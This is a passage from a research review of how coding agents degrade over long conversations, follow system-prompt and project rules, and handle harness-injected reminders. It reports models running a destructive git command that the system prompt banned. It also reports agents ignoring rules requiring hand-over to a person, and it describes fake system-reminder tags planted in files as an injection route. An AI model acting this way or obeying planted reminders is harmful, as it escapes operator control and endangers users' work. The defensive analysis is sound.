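| Claude Opus 4 | 51.9 | 30.8 | 41.7 | 47.7 |
| GPT-5 | 51.4 | 34.9 | 40.0 | 44.3 |
| GPT-5 in Codex | 50.1 | 29.0 | 35.6 | 43.9 |
| GPT-5 in Aider | 53.0 | 25.7 | 38.8 | 43.0 |
| GPT-5 in OpenHands | 52.5 | 27.2 | 35.1 | 40.3 |

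Rawal and colleagues conclude that context length alone can't explain the decline. The conversations were short, with the user's three messages averaging between 395 and 456 tokens in total, compared with 207 for the single message. In the multi-turn versions, GPT-5 scored a little lower with each of the three harnesses than on its own.

Refactoring caused the smallest loss for all five entries. The first message in those conversations contains the essential specification, which fits the idea that missing information does more damage than the number of turns. The large loss in expansion tasks may also have another cause. The researchers joined the code from all three turns before testing it, so leftover code from an early turn could break the program even if the code from the last turn was correct. The conversations also contain intermediate requests that the single message doesn't, so they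 require more work as well as more turns.

*FronTalk*, the benchmark of conversations about building web pages, has results in both directions. Its 100 conversations have ten turns each, and a simulated user adapts every request to the current state of the site. At the end, a software agent operates the finished site and checks it against 3,676 test cases. For comparison, each model also received all ten requests in one message. The forgetting rate is the share of successfully built features from the first nine turns that no longer work at the end:

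forgetting rate = 1 − (passed tests for turns 1–9 on the final site) / (passed tests for turns 1–9, each run right after its own turn).

| Model | Tests passed, one message | Tests passed, ten turns | Forgetting rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 57.2% | 75.0% | 4.5% |
| GPT-4o | 51.4% | 56.0% | 21.4% |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 67.0% | 62.5% | 15.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 77.5% | 45.5% | 22.8% |
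| DeepSeek-R1 | 60.0% | 24.7% | 34.5% |

Gemini did much better over ten turns than in one, probably because building a site in stages is easier than meeting more than 900 words of requirements at once. GPT-4o gained a little, despite losing about a fifth of the features it had built earlier. More turns seem to help when the benefit of smaller jobs outweighs the damage that later changes do to earlier work, and to hurt otherwise.

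Agents that repair existing code may be less affected. In Slinko and colleagues' SWE-TaskFlow experiment, splitting an issue into three messages had no consistent effect on the success rate. An existing project contains many clues to what the user probably wants, and the agent can read them before the second message arrives. The models in Laban's test had no existing project to read, and many of the secure-code tasks ask for new programs. That could explain the different results, but nobody has compared the two situations directly.

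### The model's own messages as a source of error

*Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human–AI Conversations* (2026) uses the term context pollution for the harm a model's earlier outputs do when they stay in the context and influence later ones. In the snowball example, the early answer of three hours would be the polluting output.

Li and colleagues tested this by editing finished conversations. They kept every user message, replaced each of the model's earlier replies with the word "Acknowledged," and had the model write its final answer again. Over 2,973 conversations, the average score rose from 55.0 to 57.7.

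The replacement also made the conversation much shorter, so another version repeated the word until each reply had its original number of words. On 264 conversations, the short replacement raised scores by 6.9 points and the long one by 6.8. The improvement therefore came from removing what the model had written, rather than from shortening the context. The lengths match only approximately, because the same number of words can produce a different number of tokens.

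The small average combines much larger effects in both directions. Blanking the replies raised scores on tool calls by 22.3 points but lowered them on Python functions by 13.3. An earlier draft of a function may contain a mistake, but it also contains work that the model would otherwise have to redo. On the pass-or-fail tasks, blanking turned 303 of 595 failures into successes and 195 of 1,329 successes into failures. Some of those results would have changed anyway when the model answered again, so Li and colleagues also had Qwen3-14B rewrite its answers with the history unchanged. In 40 selected conversations, mostly ones that had gone wrong, blanking the replies still scored about 36 points higher than this retry.

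They also replaced one reply at a time in 237 conversations that had gone worse than the single-message version. In 64 percent of these conversations, at least one replacement improved the result. On average, replacing the reply made no difference at 58 percent of the positions in a conversation and made the result worse at 11 percent. How recent a reply was had almost no relation to whether replacing it would help.

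Deleting every model message works best when the user's messages contain the whole task, as they do by design in Laban's test. *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human–AI Conversations* also tried it on telecom tasks from tau2-bench, where the agent works through tools. Success fell to zero for every model, because the deleted messages held the only copy of the tool results, and without them the agent didn't know what it had done or found out. No method the researchers tried on those tasks beat keeping the full history.

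Ordinary chat lies between these extremes. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) classified 36.4 percent of turns in real conversations as largely self-contained. A coding agent is much closer to the telecom case, since most of its context is file contents, command output and its own edits.

### Agents that copy their earlier actions

An agent's history can also mislead the agent even when the history contains no false statements. Language models are good at continuing a pattern from a few examples, and a long run contains many examples of the agent's own behaviour. *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents* (Wan, Cao and colleagues, 2026) calls the resulting tendency to repeat earlier actions "conversational inertia".

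Their first evidence comes from the models' attention weights. While writing the tenth token of a new action, for example, a model gave unusually high weight to tokens near the tenth position of its previous actions. Attention to the model's own earlier outputs grew as the history got longer, while attention to the environment's messages stayed fairly stable.

They then compared agents that saw their full history with agents that saw only the last six rounds, in eight environments including mazes, online shopping and puzzles.

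| Model | Full history | Last six rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 54.4 | 64.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48.3 | 58.6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 64.6 | 66.0 |

The comparison changes both the length and the number of examples to copy, so it can't show by itself that imitation is the cause. A training experiment gives somewhat better evidence. Wan and colleagues had Qwen3-8B propose actions from both a long and a short history, then trained it to prefer those from the short one. Afterwards it gave less weight to matching positions in its earlier outputs, and its score with the full history rose from 54.4 to 59.0. The same training barely changed Llama's average score.

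All three models are small or old, and GPT-4o-mini lost little on average from keeping the full history. In the online shopping task, it scored higher with the full history (45.5 against 37.8). None of the environments involves repairing software, where an early observation can matter many steps later.

Similar behaviour appears in reports on software agents. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026), a review of 27 papers, describes agents in long sessions that reread files and repeated tool calls that had already failed. It also describes web agents that lost track of the goal and got stuck in loops. These observations fit conversational inertia, but an agent might also repeat itself because it has no other approach to try.

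Copying can help when the earlier output is correct. In *Quantifying Laziness, Decoding Suboptimality, and Context Degradation in Large Language Models*, Ma and Liu (2025) gave models 12 facts and rules to remember, such as a project's code name. Every later user message contained 400 to 800 words of unrelated text, some of which contradicted the facts. GPT-4o still had all 12 right after 142 turns, when the researchers ran out of time, and a DeepSeek model did after 200.

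This is good evidence that a long and noisy conversation doesn't make a model forget simple facts. The test is much easier than Laban's, though, because the facts were complete from the start and never changed. GPT-4o also often repeated them word for word in its summaries, so it usually had a recent correct copy to work from.

### The compounding-error calculation

A simple calculation seems to show that long agent runs are almost bound to fail. If each step succeeds with probability *p*, if errors are independent and if a single error ruins the run, then the chance of success over *n* steps is *p*ⁿ. With 99 percent reliability per step, it is

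0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37 percent over 100 steps and 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 5 percent over 300.

By the same formula, an agent would need to get 99.85 percent of its steps right to have an even chance of finishing a 475-step run, the average length for Claude Sonnet 4.6 on ProgramBench.

The weakest assumption is that one error ruins the run. Agents make many mistakes that cost them only a step or two, such as opening the wrong file or mistyping a command. A failed test even tells the agent that something needs fixing. Suppose that an agent on track makes an error with probability *e* at each step, and that an agent off track gets back on track with probability *r*. The chance that it is on track after *n* steps is then

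*r*/(*r* + *e*) + *e*/(*r* + *e*) × (1 − *e* − *r*)ⁿ.

When *r* = 0, this is the original formula. Otherwise, the chance levels off at *r*/(*r* + *e*) instead of falling to zero. The table keeps the error rate at 1 percent per step.

| Chance of recovery per step | On track after 100 steps | On track after 300 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37% | 5% |
| 1% | 57% | 50% |
| 5% | 83% | 83% |
| 10% | 91% | 91% |
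| 50% | 98% | 98% |

An agent that recovers from an error within about ten steps on average is therefore as likely to be on track after 300 steps as after 100. That long-run probability depends only on the ratio of the recovery chance *r* to the error rate *e*, so doubling *r* raises it as much as halving *e*.

Real runs fall between the two models, because some errors are permanent. If one error in 20 can't be undone, such as deleting the only copy of a file, the chance of avoiding a permanent error over 300 steps is about 86 percent, and that chance falls as the run gets longer. Context pollution and inertia could also make recovery less likely as failed attempts pile up, so *r* may not stay constant.

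Recovery is difficult to measure from final scores alone. In Cuadron and Gupta's chains of 20 coding requests, agents completed 95 percent of single requests and 51 percent of whole chains. If errors were independent, they would have completed only 0.95²⁰, or 36 percent, of chains. Recovery could explain the difference, but so could some chains being easier than others. If requests always succeeded in half the chains and succeeded 90 percent of the time in the other half, the average per request would still be 95 percent, and 56 percent of chains would succeed without any recovery.

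Errors accumulate when nothing alerts the model to them. In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) had 19 models make a series of edits to documents from 52 fields, including code. After 20 interactions, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 had corrupted an average of 25 percent of the content. That is equivalent to losing about 1.4 percent of the remaining content per interaction, although the damage came from occasional severe errors rather than steady small losses.

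Checking old work after each change can prevent much of this forgetting. *FronTalk* added an agent that tried out the website after every turn, checked it against every request so far and had the model fix what was broken. The forgetting rate fell to nearly zero, and GPT-4o's sites passed 65.3 percent of tests, up from 56.0 percent.

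## How well do models follow long system prompts and project rules?

An agent can write code that passes every test and still break the rules in its context. Production harnesses include many such rules, from Git safety to commit message format. In the most detailed evaluation so far, models followed most rules but rarely got through a whole task without breaking one.

### OctoBench

*OCTOBENCH* (Ding, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 217 tasks in 34 coding environments, using three production harnesses: Claude Code, Kilo (an open-source agent for the VS Code editor) and Droid (Factory's agent). Some of the researchers work for MiniMax, which makes two of the eight models.

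The rules came from system prompts, system reminders, user messages, repository instruction files, skills, memory files and tool definitions. The researchers wrote 72 tasks by hand and had a model expand the set to 217. For the tasks centred on the system prompt, they chose rules that agents often break in practice and wrote user requests that tempted the agent to break them. The scores therefore don't estimate how often agents break rules in ordinary work.

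An agent running GPT-5.1 attempted each task 16 times, and GPT-5.1 then built the checklists by listing the requirements that appeared in the records of those runs. People helped review the lists. The checklists contain 7,098 yes-or-no checks, about 33 per task. Almost four in five concern formats, styles and policies, and only one in eight tests whether the agent wrote the required code.

OctoBench has two scores. With *N* tasks,

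check success rate = (1/*N*) Σᵢ (checks passed in task *i* / checks that applied in task *i*)

instance success rate = (tasks in which every applicable check passed) / *N*.

| Model | Checks passed | Tasks with every check passed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 85.6% | 28.1% |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 83.9% | 18.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81.1% | 14.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 80.9% | 14.7% |
| ChatGLM-4.6 | 80.4% | 12.7% |
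| MiniMax-M2 | 80.3% | 9.8% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 80.1% | 13.0% |
| Doubao Seed 1.8 | 79.8% | 9.7% |

All eight models date from 2025, so current models may do better.

The gap between the columns is large, but it would be much larger if checks failed independently. If Opus 4.5 had an independent 85.6 percent chance of passing each of 33 checks, it would pass all of them in 0.856³³, or about 0.6 percent, of tasks. It passed all of them in 28 percent, so the failures must be concentrated in some tasks. Ding and colleagues left out checks that didn't apply to a run, which lowers the number per task, but independent failures would produce 28 percent only with about eight checks.

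One mistake can fail several checks. For example, an agent that never opens a skill file is likely to fail both the check on choosing the skill and the checks on following its workflow. In the tasks where Opus 4.5 broke any rule, it passed about 80 percent of the checks on average, so a typical flawed run failed six or seven checks.

### Differences between sources and harnesses

The table shows results in Kilo by the source of the rule.

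| Source | Opus 4.5: checks passed | Opus 4.5: all passed | Sonnet 4.5: checks passed | Sonnet 4.5: all passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | 91.0% | 37.1% | 82.5% | 12.7% |
| Tool definitions | 93.6% | 54.2% | 90.0% | 37.3% |
| User messages | 85.6% | 70.1% | 77.9% | 51.7% |
| System reminders | 95.8% | 86.9% | 93.0% | 78.7% |
| AGENTS.md | 98.8% | 91.7% | 97.0% | 87.5% |
| Memory files | 98.8% | 92.6% | 85.8% | 66.7% |

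Both models followed AGENTS.md better than the system prompt. This doesn't show that rules work better in AGENTS.md, because the two sources contained different rules, and the system prompts included some chosen for being hard to follow. A source with more checks also gives a model more chances to fail one. Skills caused the most trouble in Claude Code, where Opus 4.5 passed every skill check in 58 percent of the relevant tasks and MiniMax-M2.1 did so in 12 percent.

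Opus 4.5 completed 28 percent of tasks without a failure in Claude Code, 20 percent in Kilo and 40 percent in Droid. For Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 17, 4 and 8 percent. Ding and colleagues conclude that many models cope poorly with a change of harness, but the harnesses ran different tasks. The overall averages match the averages by harness only if about 81 percent of the tasks ran in Claude Code, 12 percent in Kilo and 6 percent in Droid. Droid would then have run about 13 tasks, so its 40 percent score for Opus 4.5 has a standard error of roughly 14 points. The skill results come only from Claude Code, which probably lowered Claude Code's scores.

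Most models passed all checks less often in longer interactions, although Opus 4.5 held steady. *OCTOBENCH* attributes the decline to "context fatigue". But longer runs also tend to involve harder tasks and give an agent more opportunities to break a rule, so the results don't show how much of the decline length itself causes. *MTAC-IFBench* (2026), a multi-turn coding benchmark, also found that instruction-following fell rapidly as interactions grew longer.

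### When two instructions conflict

The main OctoBench tasks contain no deliberate contradictions. In each of 32 separate tasks, the researchers introduced exactly one contradiction between two sources and recorded which source the model followed.

| Conflict | What the model followed | Range across eight models |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt and user request | System prompt | 36–60% |
| System prompt and project file | System prompt | 61–94% |
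| User request and project file | User request | 67–96% |

When instructions conflicted, models usually didn't follow the project file, but they split almost evenly between following the system prompt and following the user. The content of the rule mattered a great deal. In one scenario, the system prompt banned `git reset --hard`, a Git command that can destroy work, and the user asked for it. Six of the eight models never ran the command, while Doubao Seed 1.8 ran it in 75 percent of cases and ChatGLM-4.6 ran it every time. But when the system prompt set a 300-word limit and the user wanted as much detail as possible, no model kept to the limit in more than 67 percent of cases.

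With so few tasks, differences between individual models are uncertain. It's also debatable which instruction a model should follow in some of these cases. A company might intend a word limit as a firm rule or as a default that users can override.

### How far to trust the model judges

GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro graded the runs. No tested model's rank changed by more than one place between judges, but Opus 4.5's share of flawless tasks ranged from 25.9 percent with Gemini as the judge to 31.3 percent with Sonnet.

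Judges can agree and still share the same errors, and small error rates greatly affect the all-or-nothing score. If a judge wrongly fails 1 percent of the checks an agent met, a perfect run over 33 checks has a 72 percent chance of a perfect score. At 2 percent, the chance is 51 percent. Some checks were also faulty. In a human audit, more than 95 percent were clear and well grounded, but even a 5 percent fault rate would mean one or two doubtful checks in the average task.

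Judges can also be too generous. *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) describes an experiment with ten simultaneous instructions. A model judge rated 65.7 percent of answers as fully compliant, while a program rated 21.3 percent as fully compliant. OctoBench's share of checks passed is therefore more dependable than its share of tasks that pass every check.

### Rules the agent never reads

Agents also break rules they haven't seen. *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules* (2026) tested four agents on open-source projects' policies for AI-written code. Without a reminder, the agents opened the relevant policy file in only 12 of 347 runs, and 242 of 248 violations happened in runs where the agent hadn't opened it.

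Showing the agents a rule helped in some cases. Quoting the rule on disclosing AI involvement raised compliance from 37 to 77 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code. But the agents never complied with a rule that required them to hand work over to a person, even when shown it. Adding a step, such as a disclosure, may be easier for agents than stopping before the job is finished.

Dang and colleagues also found that giving agents a consolidated version of a project's policies reduced violations, but even in its best setup, the best model still broke about 30 percent of the policies. Many violations occurred while the agent was working and left no trace in the final code.

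### What happens as instructions multiply

OctoBench can't show how much the number of rules matters, because its tasks differ in many other ways. Simpler experiments vary the number directly. *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?* (Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues, 2025) introduced IFScale, a test in which a model writes a business report that has to include between 10 and 500 specified words. Each word counts as one instruction. With 500 words, the best of 20 models included 68 percent of them. *Curating Always-Loaded Context for LLM Agents* (2026) rescored the published reports, including some from additional model configurations, and found 92 to 100 percent compliance with 10 words and 7 to 69 percent with 500.

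Newer models do much better on this test. *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions*, a post from Arize, which sells monitoring tools for AI agents, reports a May 2026 rerun with a larger vocabulary. GPT-5.5 included 99 percent of the words even when given 5,000, apart from one dip at 4,000. DeepSeek V4 Pro began to omit words at about 750, and Claude Opus 4.7 included only about half of the words when given 5,000.

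Including a required word is an unusually easy rule to follow, though, because the model only has to do it once. An agent has to obey a ban on changing Git's settings at every step. Arize also cautions that success with keywords doesn't prove that a model will follow every kind of instruction in a long file.

*Prompt Design at Scale* (Eliav, 2026) used a wider mix of rules. They required some words and banned others, specified the exact opening word and closing sentence, and set the number of paragraphs and a range for the word count. A program checked every rule, and the table gives the percentage of essays that followed all of them.

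| Model | 10 rules | 20 rules | 40 rules | 80 rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.8 | 75.0 | 23.8 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 91.9 | 82.5 | 31.2 | 1.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85.0 | 59.4 | 11.9 | 0 |
| Qwen 35B | 72.5 | 45.0 | 10.0 | 0 |
| Qwen 27B | 58.8 | 35.0 | 9.4 | 0.6 |

Some decline is inevitable, because more rules mean more chances to fail. If Sonnet 5 had stayed as reliable on each rule as it was with ten, it would have followed all 40 in about 77 percent of essays (0.938⁴). It did so in 24 percent, so it also became less reliable on individual rules. This may be partly because fitting more required words into an essay of fixed length is harder. Moving the rules from the system prompt to the user message helped two models, hurt two others and made no clear difference to Sonnet 5.

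Kutomanov tried to remove that difficulty by using rules that can't interfere with each other. GPT-4o mini had to copy meaningless text while replacing certain words with others. It could handle about 37 replacement rules at 95 percent accuracy, or about half as many when it had to replace every word. The test covered only one small, old model, but the result suggests that the number of rules alone can reduce compliance.

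More demanding rules use up the capacity much faster. Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, gave 15 models up to 12 constraints on a short text, such as avoiding a letter or writing an exact number of paragraphs. With *k* constraints, the average chance of meeting any one of them was close to

72.0% × 0.922^(*k* − 1).

GPT-5.5 met all the constraints at least half the time when given up to six. Twelve of the models fell below that rate with three or fewer. Asking a model to correct its answer, or taking the best of five attempts, raised the number of constraints it could meet at that rate by only one or two.

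Vasileva also found that failures were nearly independent, unlike those in OctoBench. This could be because Vasileva mixed constraints at random and kept their average difficulty constant, while OctoBench's tasks vary in difficulty, and an agent that misses a skill or a file breaks several rules at once.

### Do AGENTS.md and CLAUDE.md help?

According to *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (2026), about 53 percent of the statements in an average project's instruction files are rules, 30 percent describe the project, and 18 percent are references such as commands. A file could therefore help an agent by giving it useful information about the code, or it could change how the agent works without making it more successful.

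*Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 300 SWE-bench tasks and 138 new tasks from 12 Python projects whose developers had written instruction files. The table shows the percentage of the new tasks each agent solved.

| Agent and model | No file | File written by a model | Developers' file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.5 | 73.2 | 65.2 | 70.3 |
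| Codex, GPT-5.2 | 65.2 | 68.1 | 68.1 |
| Codex, GPT-5.1 mini | 54.3 | 50.7 | 55.8 |
| Qwen Code, Qwen3-30B-Coder | 45.7 | 47.1 | 53.6 |

On average, the developers' files raised the success rate by 2.4 points and the model-written ones lowered it by about 2, but neither change was statistically significant. File length had no clear effect either.

The agents acted on the files, using the package manager uv 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and fewer than 0.01 times otherwise. They also ran more tests and read more code, which helps explain why model-written files raised costs by 20 percent or more. Project overviews didn't help agents find the relevant files sooner. But when the researchers deleted the projects' other documentation, model-written files raised success by 2.7 percent on average, so they may be more useful in poorly documented projects.

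A smaller study gives a possible reason for the lack of effect. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) compared runs with and without instruction files on 17 tasks. Claude Code solved 55.6 percent with the full file and 53.3 percent without it, while Codex solved 56.9 percent with it and 58.8 percent without it. In the near misses examined, the agents had made design mistakes or introduced bugs that more information about the project would not have fixed. The study is too small to rule out a moderate benefit, since it had only a 57 percent chance of detecting even a 30-point difference.

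The evidence on whether project rules files save time and tokens is mixed. *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files* (2026) found that agents with an AGENTS.md file finished in 130 seconds on average, compared with 163 without one, and produced 20 percent fewer output tokens. Much may depend on what the file contains. In one of Khatri's projects, the file included a warning that the full test suite takes over 20 minutes. With the warning, Claude Code ran the full suite 2.4 times per attempt instead of 3.7 and finished about 23 percent sooner. A file with instructions to test more could easily have the opposite effect.

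In another experiment, run in April 2026 and published that October, Polandra, Higo and Kula tested which parts of an AGENTS.md file matter (*The Role of Agentic Instruction Categories for Code Generation*, 2026). They had agents rebuild five small Python libraries from that file alone, and tried all 31 combinations of five kinds of content, including an overview, descriptions of functions and steps for rebuilding the library. GPT-5.4 passed all the original tests in 13 percent of its attempts, and Gemma 4 never did.

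GPT-5.4 did best with files that included rebuilding steps, at 16.25 percent, but the next-best category was at 12.5 percent, a difference of three libraries out of 80. Including every category didn't reliably help. Polandra and colleagues ran each combination once per library and always supplied a file, so the experiment can't show whether having an AGENTS.md helps. An agent in daily use can also read the existing code.

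### Anthropic's move from rules to guidance

In July 2026, Anthropic announced that it had removed over 80 percent of Claude Code's system prompt for newer models such as Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5. The old prompt included instructions to write no comments by default, never to write comment blocks longer than one line, and not to create planning documents unless the user asked. The new prompt includes an instruction to write code that resembles the surrounding code and to "match its comment density, naming, and idiom".

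Anthropic says earlier models needed strict rules to prevent bad outcomes, even though the rules were wrong for some requests. A rule limiting comments, for instance, is wrong for complicated code that may need a long one. Its staff also found contradictory instructions in records of their own sessions, such as one that asked for documentation "as appropriate" and another that banned comments. The model usually worked out what the user wanted, but needed more reasoning to do so. Anthropic moved some of the old material, such as the instructions for code review, into skills that the model loads when needed.

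Anthropic's only evidence for the change is its statement that it caused "no measurable loss on our coding evaluations". It doesn't name the evaluations or give any scores. If the evaluations mostly measure whether code works, they would probably miss changes in comments, unrequested files or Git safety. Liu and Han found that much longer instructions barely changed success, so a similar score with a shorter prompt is weak evidence that the deleted rules had no effect on behaviour.

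General guidance is also harder to test. A program can detect a comment longer than one line, but deciding whether comments match the surrounding code takes judgement. A harness that replaces rules with guidance may suit users better but give evaluators fewer clear violations to count.

### Too many rules, or the wrong rules?

The instruction-count experiments show that the number of instructions matters, but it probably explains only part of the failure in OctoBench. The models Eliav tested followed all 40 rules in 9 to 31 percent of essays. If failures were independent, they broke only about 3 to 6 percent of individual rules. The models in OctoBench failed 14 to 20 percent of about 33 checks. The two sets of models differ, but the gap suggests that rules for coding agents are harder to follow than a similar number of rules for essays.

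Direct contradictions can't explain most of those failures either, because the researchers checked that the rules in the main tasks were consistent. But consistent rules can still interfere with each other. In *When Instructions Multiply* (2025), Claude 3.5 obeyed a limit on characters per line 97 percent of the time when it was the only instruction, but only 2 percent of the time when it was given with five others. The number of instructions is unlikely to be the cause, since there were only six. Such interference may be uncommon, since Vasileva found almost none between most pairs of constraints.

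Forgetting seems to be part of the problem. When Ding and colleagues told models which checks they had failed and had them try again, the share of tasks completed without a failed check rose from 21 to 38 percent for ChatGLM-4.6 and from 38 to 46 percent for Opus 4.5. Some of the gain may have come from having a second attempt. Even with this feedback, each model still failed at least one check on more than half of the tasks.

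An outdated rule causes a different problem, because an agent can do harm by obeying it. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) cites an experiment in which Claude Code and Codex followed an outdated instruction file in about 90 percent of their choices. Adding one sentence raised the share of choices that agreed with the actual code from 4 to 91 percent. Shortening a file wouldn't fix this if the outdated rule stayed in it.

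Enforcing a rule outside the model may work better than any wording when an agent must not break that rule. The same paper cites ContextCov, a tool that turns the rules in AGENTS.md into automatic checks. Compliance was 88.3 percent with the checks and 67.0 percent when the same rules appeared only in the prompt. The checks work only for rules that a program can verify, so they suit a ban on a Git command much better than a request to match the style of the surrounding code.

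## What do injected reminders do?

A production harness often adds text, called system reminders, to the conversation while the agent works. Some reminders give the model new information, such as a change to a file, and others repeat a rule the model has already read. In chat experiments, repeating instructions slows the model's drift away from them but doesn't stop it. The few tests in coding agents have found small gains or none, and they mostly used reminders unlike those in everyday products.

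### What triggers a reminder and where it goes

*Prompt Assembly Pipeline*, an analysis of leaked source code from Claude Code 2.1.88, counts more than 50 types of reminder. Most follow an event, such as a tool result, a permission decision or a compaction, and some repeat on a schedule. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes a smaller system in OpenDev, an open-source coding agent that checks for eight conditions before each model call. The table includes examples from both, plus two that *Claude Code Demystified* (2026) found by logging Claude Code's requests.

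| Event | Harness | What the harness adds |
|---|---|---|
| The project has a CLAUDE.md file | Claude Code | The file's text, with a statement that it overrides default behaviour |
| Someone changes a file outside the session | Claude Code | A notice and the changed lines |
| The user switches on plan mode | Claude Code | A ban on edits (except to a plan file) and a five-phase workflow |
| An outside service connects | Claude Code | Instructions for using that service |
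| A user's hook prints something | Claude Code | The printed text |
| The agent tries to finish with to-do items open | OpenDev | A list of the open items |
| The agent reads five or more times in a row | OpenDev | A nudge to stop exploring |

Claude Code puts the reminder inside a user message or a tool result, wrapped in `<system-reminder>` tags. OpenDev sends it as a separate message with the user role. Anthropic's API also delivers tool results in the user role, so the model can receive many "user" messages in a turn where the person typed only one.

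According to *Peeking Into Claude Code* (2026), Claude Code's system prompt includes a notice that tool results and user messages may contain reminder tags, and that these tags hold information from the system and have no direct relation to the surrounding text. Without this notice, the model could easily mistake a reminder for part of the user's request.

The same investigation found that Claude Code sends an extra reminder and a shorter list of tools in its non-interactive mode, which runs a single request from a script. A benchmark that uses this mode therefore gives the model slightly different input than a developer's interactive session would.

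### An example

Suppose the user edits auth.ts in another window while the agent is working on it. The copy that the agent read earlier is now out of date, and the agent could overwrite the user's change. Claude Code detects the edit and adds a reminder with these parts:

| Text | Purpose |
|---|---|
| auth.ts "was modified, either by the user or by a linter" | Warns the model that its copy is old (a linter is a program that checks or tidies code) |
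| "This change was intentional", with a request not to revert it | Protects the user's work |
| "Don't tell the user this, since they are already aware" | Prevents a pointless comment |
| The changed lines, with line numbers | Saves the agent from reading the file again |

The harness can detect that the file changed, but probably not why. If another program changed auth.ts by mistake, the reminder that the change was intentional would be false, and the user might not know about the change. An agent that didn't mention it would then look careless or even dishonest, although it was following an instruction the user couldn't see.

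### Why the text goes at the end

Cost is one reason to put updates in a later user message or tool result instead of the system prompt. Anthropic's *Lessons from building Claude Code* (2026) explains that editing the system prompt loses the benefit of caching for everything after it. With 100,000 tokens of cached history, adding a sentence to the system prompt would mean paying full price for all of them. Adding a 200-token reminder at the end would cost about as much as 10,200 uncached tokens, because the cached history is billed at a tenth of the normal price.

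Developers also expect recent text to have more influence. OpenDev's developers saw agents stop following early instructions in sessions with more than 15 tool calls. For example, an agent told to run the tests after every edit would do so at first and later stop. The developers report that reminders fixed this and other failures, but give no figures.

One possible cause is that models attend less to the system prompt as the conversation grows. *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs* (2024) measured this attention in 12 conversations with LLaMA2-7B. In the part of the model that the paper shows, attention to the system prompt fell sharply from one turn to the next and stayed roughly level within each turn. LLaMA2-7B has a context window of only 4,096 tokens, so the result is weak evidence about current models.

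Anthropic reports that earlier Claude models were sometimes more likely to follow instructions at the end of the context than at the start. If newer models need less repetition, as Anthropic's shortened system prompt suggests, reminders that repeat rules should matter less. A reminder about a changed file would still be useful, because even a model that follows every instruction can't know about an edit it hasn't seen.

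Agents also don't reliably look such information up. In *Delivery, Not Storage* (2026), an agent made no searches in 114 turns, even though it had a store of facts relevant to its task, tools for searching that store and explicit guidance to use them.

### How much authority a reminder has

Anthropic's documentation page *Mid-conversation system messages and tool changes* says that Claude treats a user message as coming from the end user and gives system instructions priority when the two conflict. When a harness puts a reminder inside a user message, the reminder has the user's level of authority, and the model has to work out from the tag and the wording how much weight to give it.

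The wording of instructions doesn't always show which one the model should follow. Claude Code introduces CLAUDE.md with the sentence "These instructions OVERRIDE any default behavior", and its plan-mode reminder is worded to take precedence over all other instructions. If CLAUDE.md requires a commit after every change and the user switches on plan mode, which bans commits, the wording gives both instructions priority. A person would see that the user wants no commits yet, and a capable model probably would too, but only by inferring the user's intent.

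Fake reminders are a harder problem. An attacker can put a system-reminder tag in a file or web page that the agent will read. The agent can't reliably identify the fake by its position, because genuine reminders also appear in tool results. Southbridge Research's *Prompt Engineering The Art of Instructing AI* quotes a Claude Code tool definition in which reading an empty file returns a reminder in place of the contents.

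Some developers guard against part of this. *agent-sdk 0.11.0*, a toolkit for building agents, neutralises any reminder tags inside the text of a reminder, so copied material can't close the real tag early. That alone wouldn't protect against a complete fake reminder in an ordinary file.

Anthropic now offers a stronger separation by letting developers add a message in the system role partway through a conversation. This keeps the cache intact and gives the message the operator's authority. The harness sets the role, so words in a file can't change it. But Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 may ignore a genuine system message that comes directly after a tool result, evidently because Anthropic trained them to resist malicious instructions in tool results. For these two models, Anthropic recommends putting anything the user types mid-task in a user message instead.

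### Hidden text and repetition

Users usually don't see reminders, though they pay for them. *Transparency & Trust* criticises Claude Code for this, and *Prompt Assembly Pipeline* estimates that reminders add about 60,000 tokens over a 30-turn session. Researchers who judge an agent from the on-screen conversation may also blame the model for behaviour that a hidden reminder prompted.

Too many reminders can distract the agent. In early versions of OpenDev, some fired at every step, and the agent got stuck responding to them instead of doing the task. OpenDev now reminds the agent about unfinished to-do items at most twice and about recovering from an error at most three times. Anthropic's system messages can last for a single turn, so old copies don't pile up. In ConnectOnion, another agent framework, the *system_reminder* plugin suggests running the tests after the agent writes a file,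 and adds that the model can ignore the suggestion if it doesn't apply.

Anthropic's chat app had a related feature, the long-conversation reminder, which users complained about in 2025. One of its instructions was for Claude to stay aware of whether it was in a roleplay or a normal conversation. Complaints can't establish how often the reminder made answers worse, and most of its text has little to do with coding.

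### Does repeating instructions slow drift?

The most detailed controlled test uses role-play rather than coding. In *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026) had four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, play a student with ADHD who tells a friend about the school day. They ran 1,200 conversations of 28 messages each. After every four messages, four models rated how strongly the student showed 18 symptoms, giving a total score from 0 to 54. Without intervention, the average score fell from 27.5 to 7.6 as the models slipped out of character.

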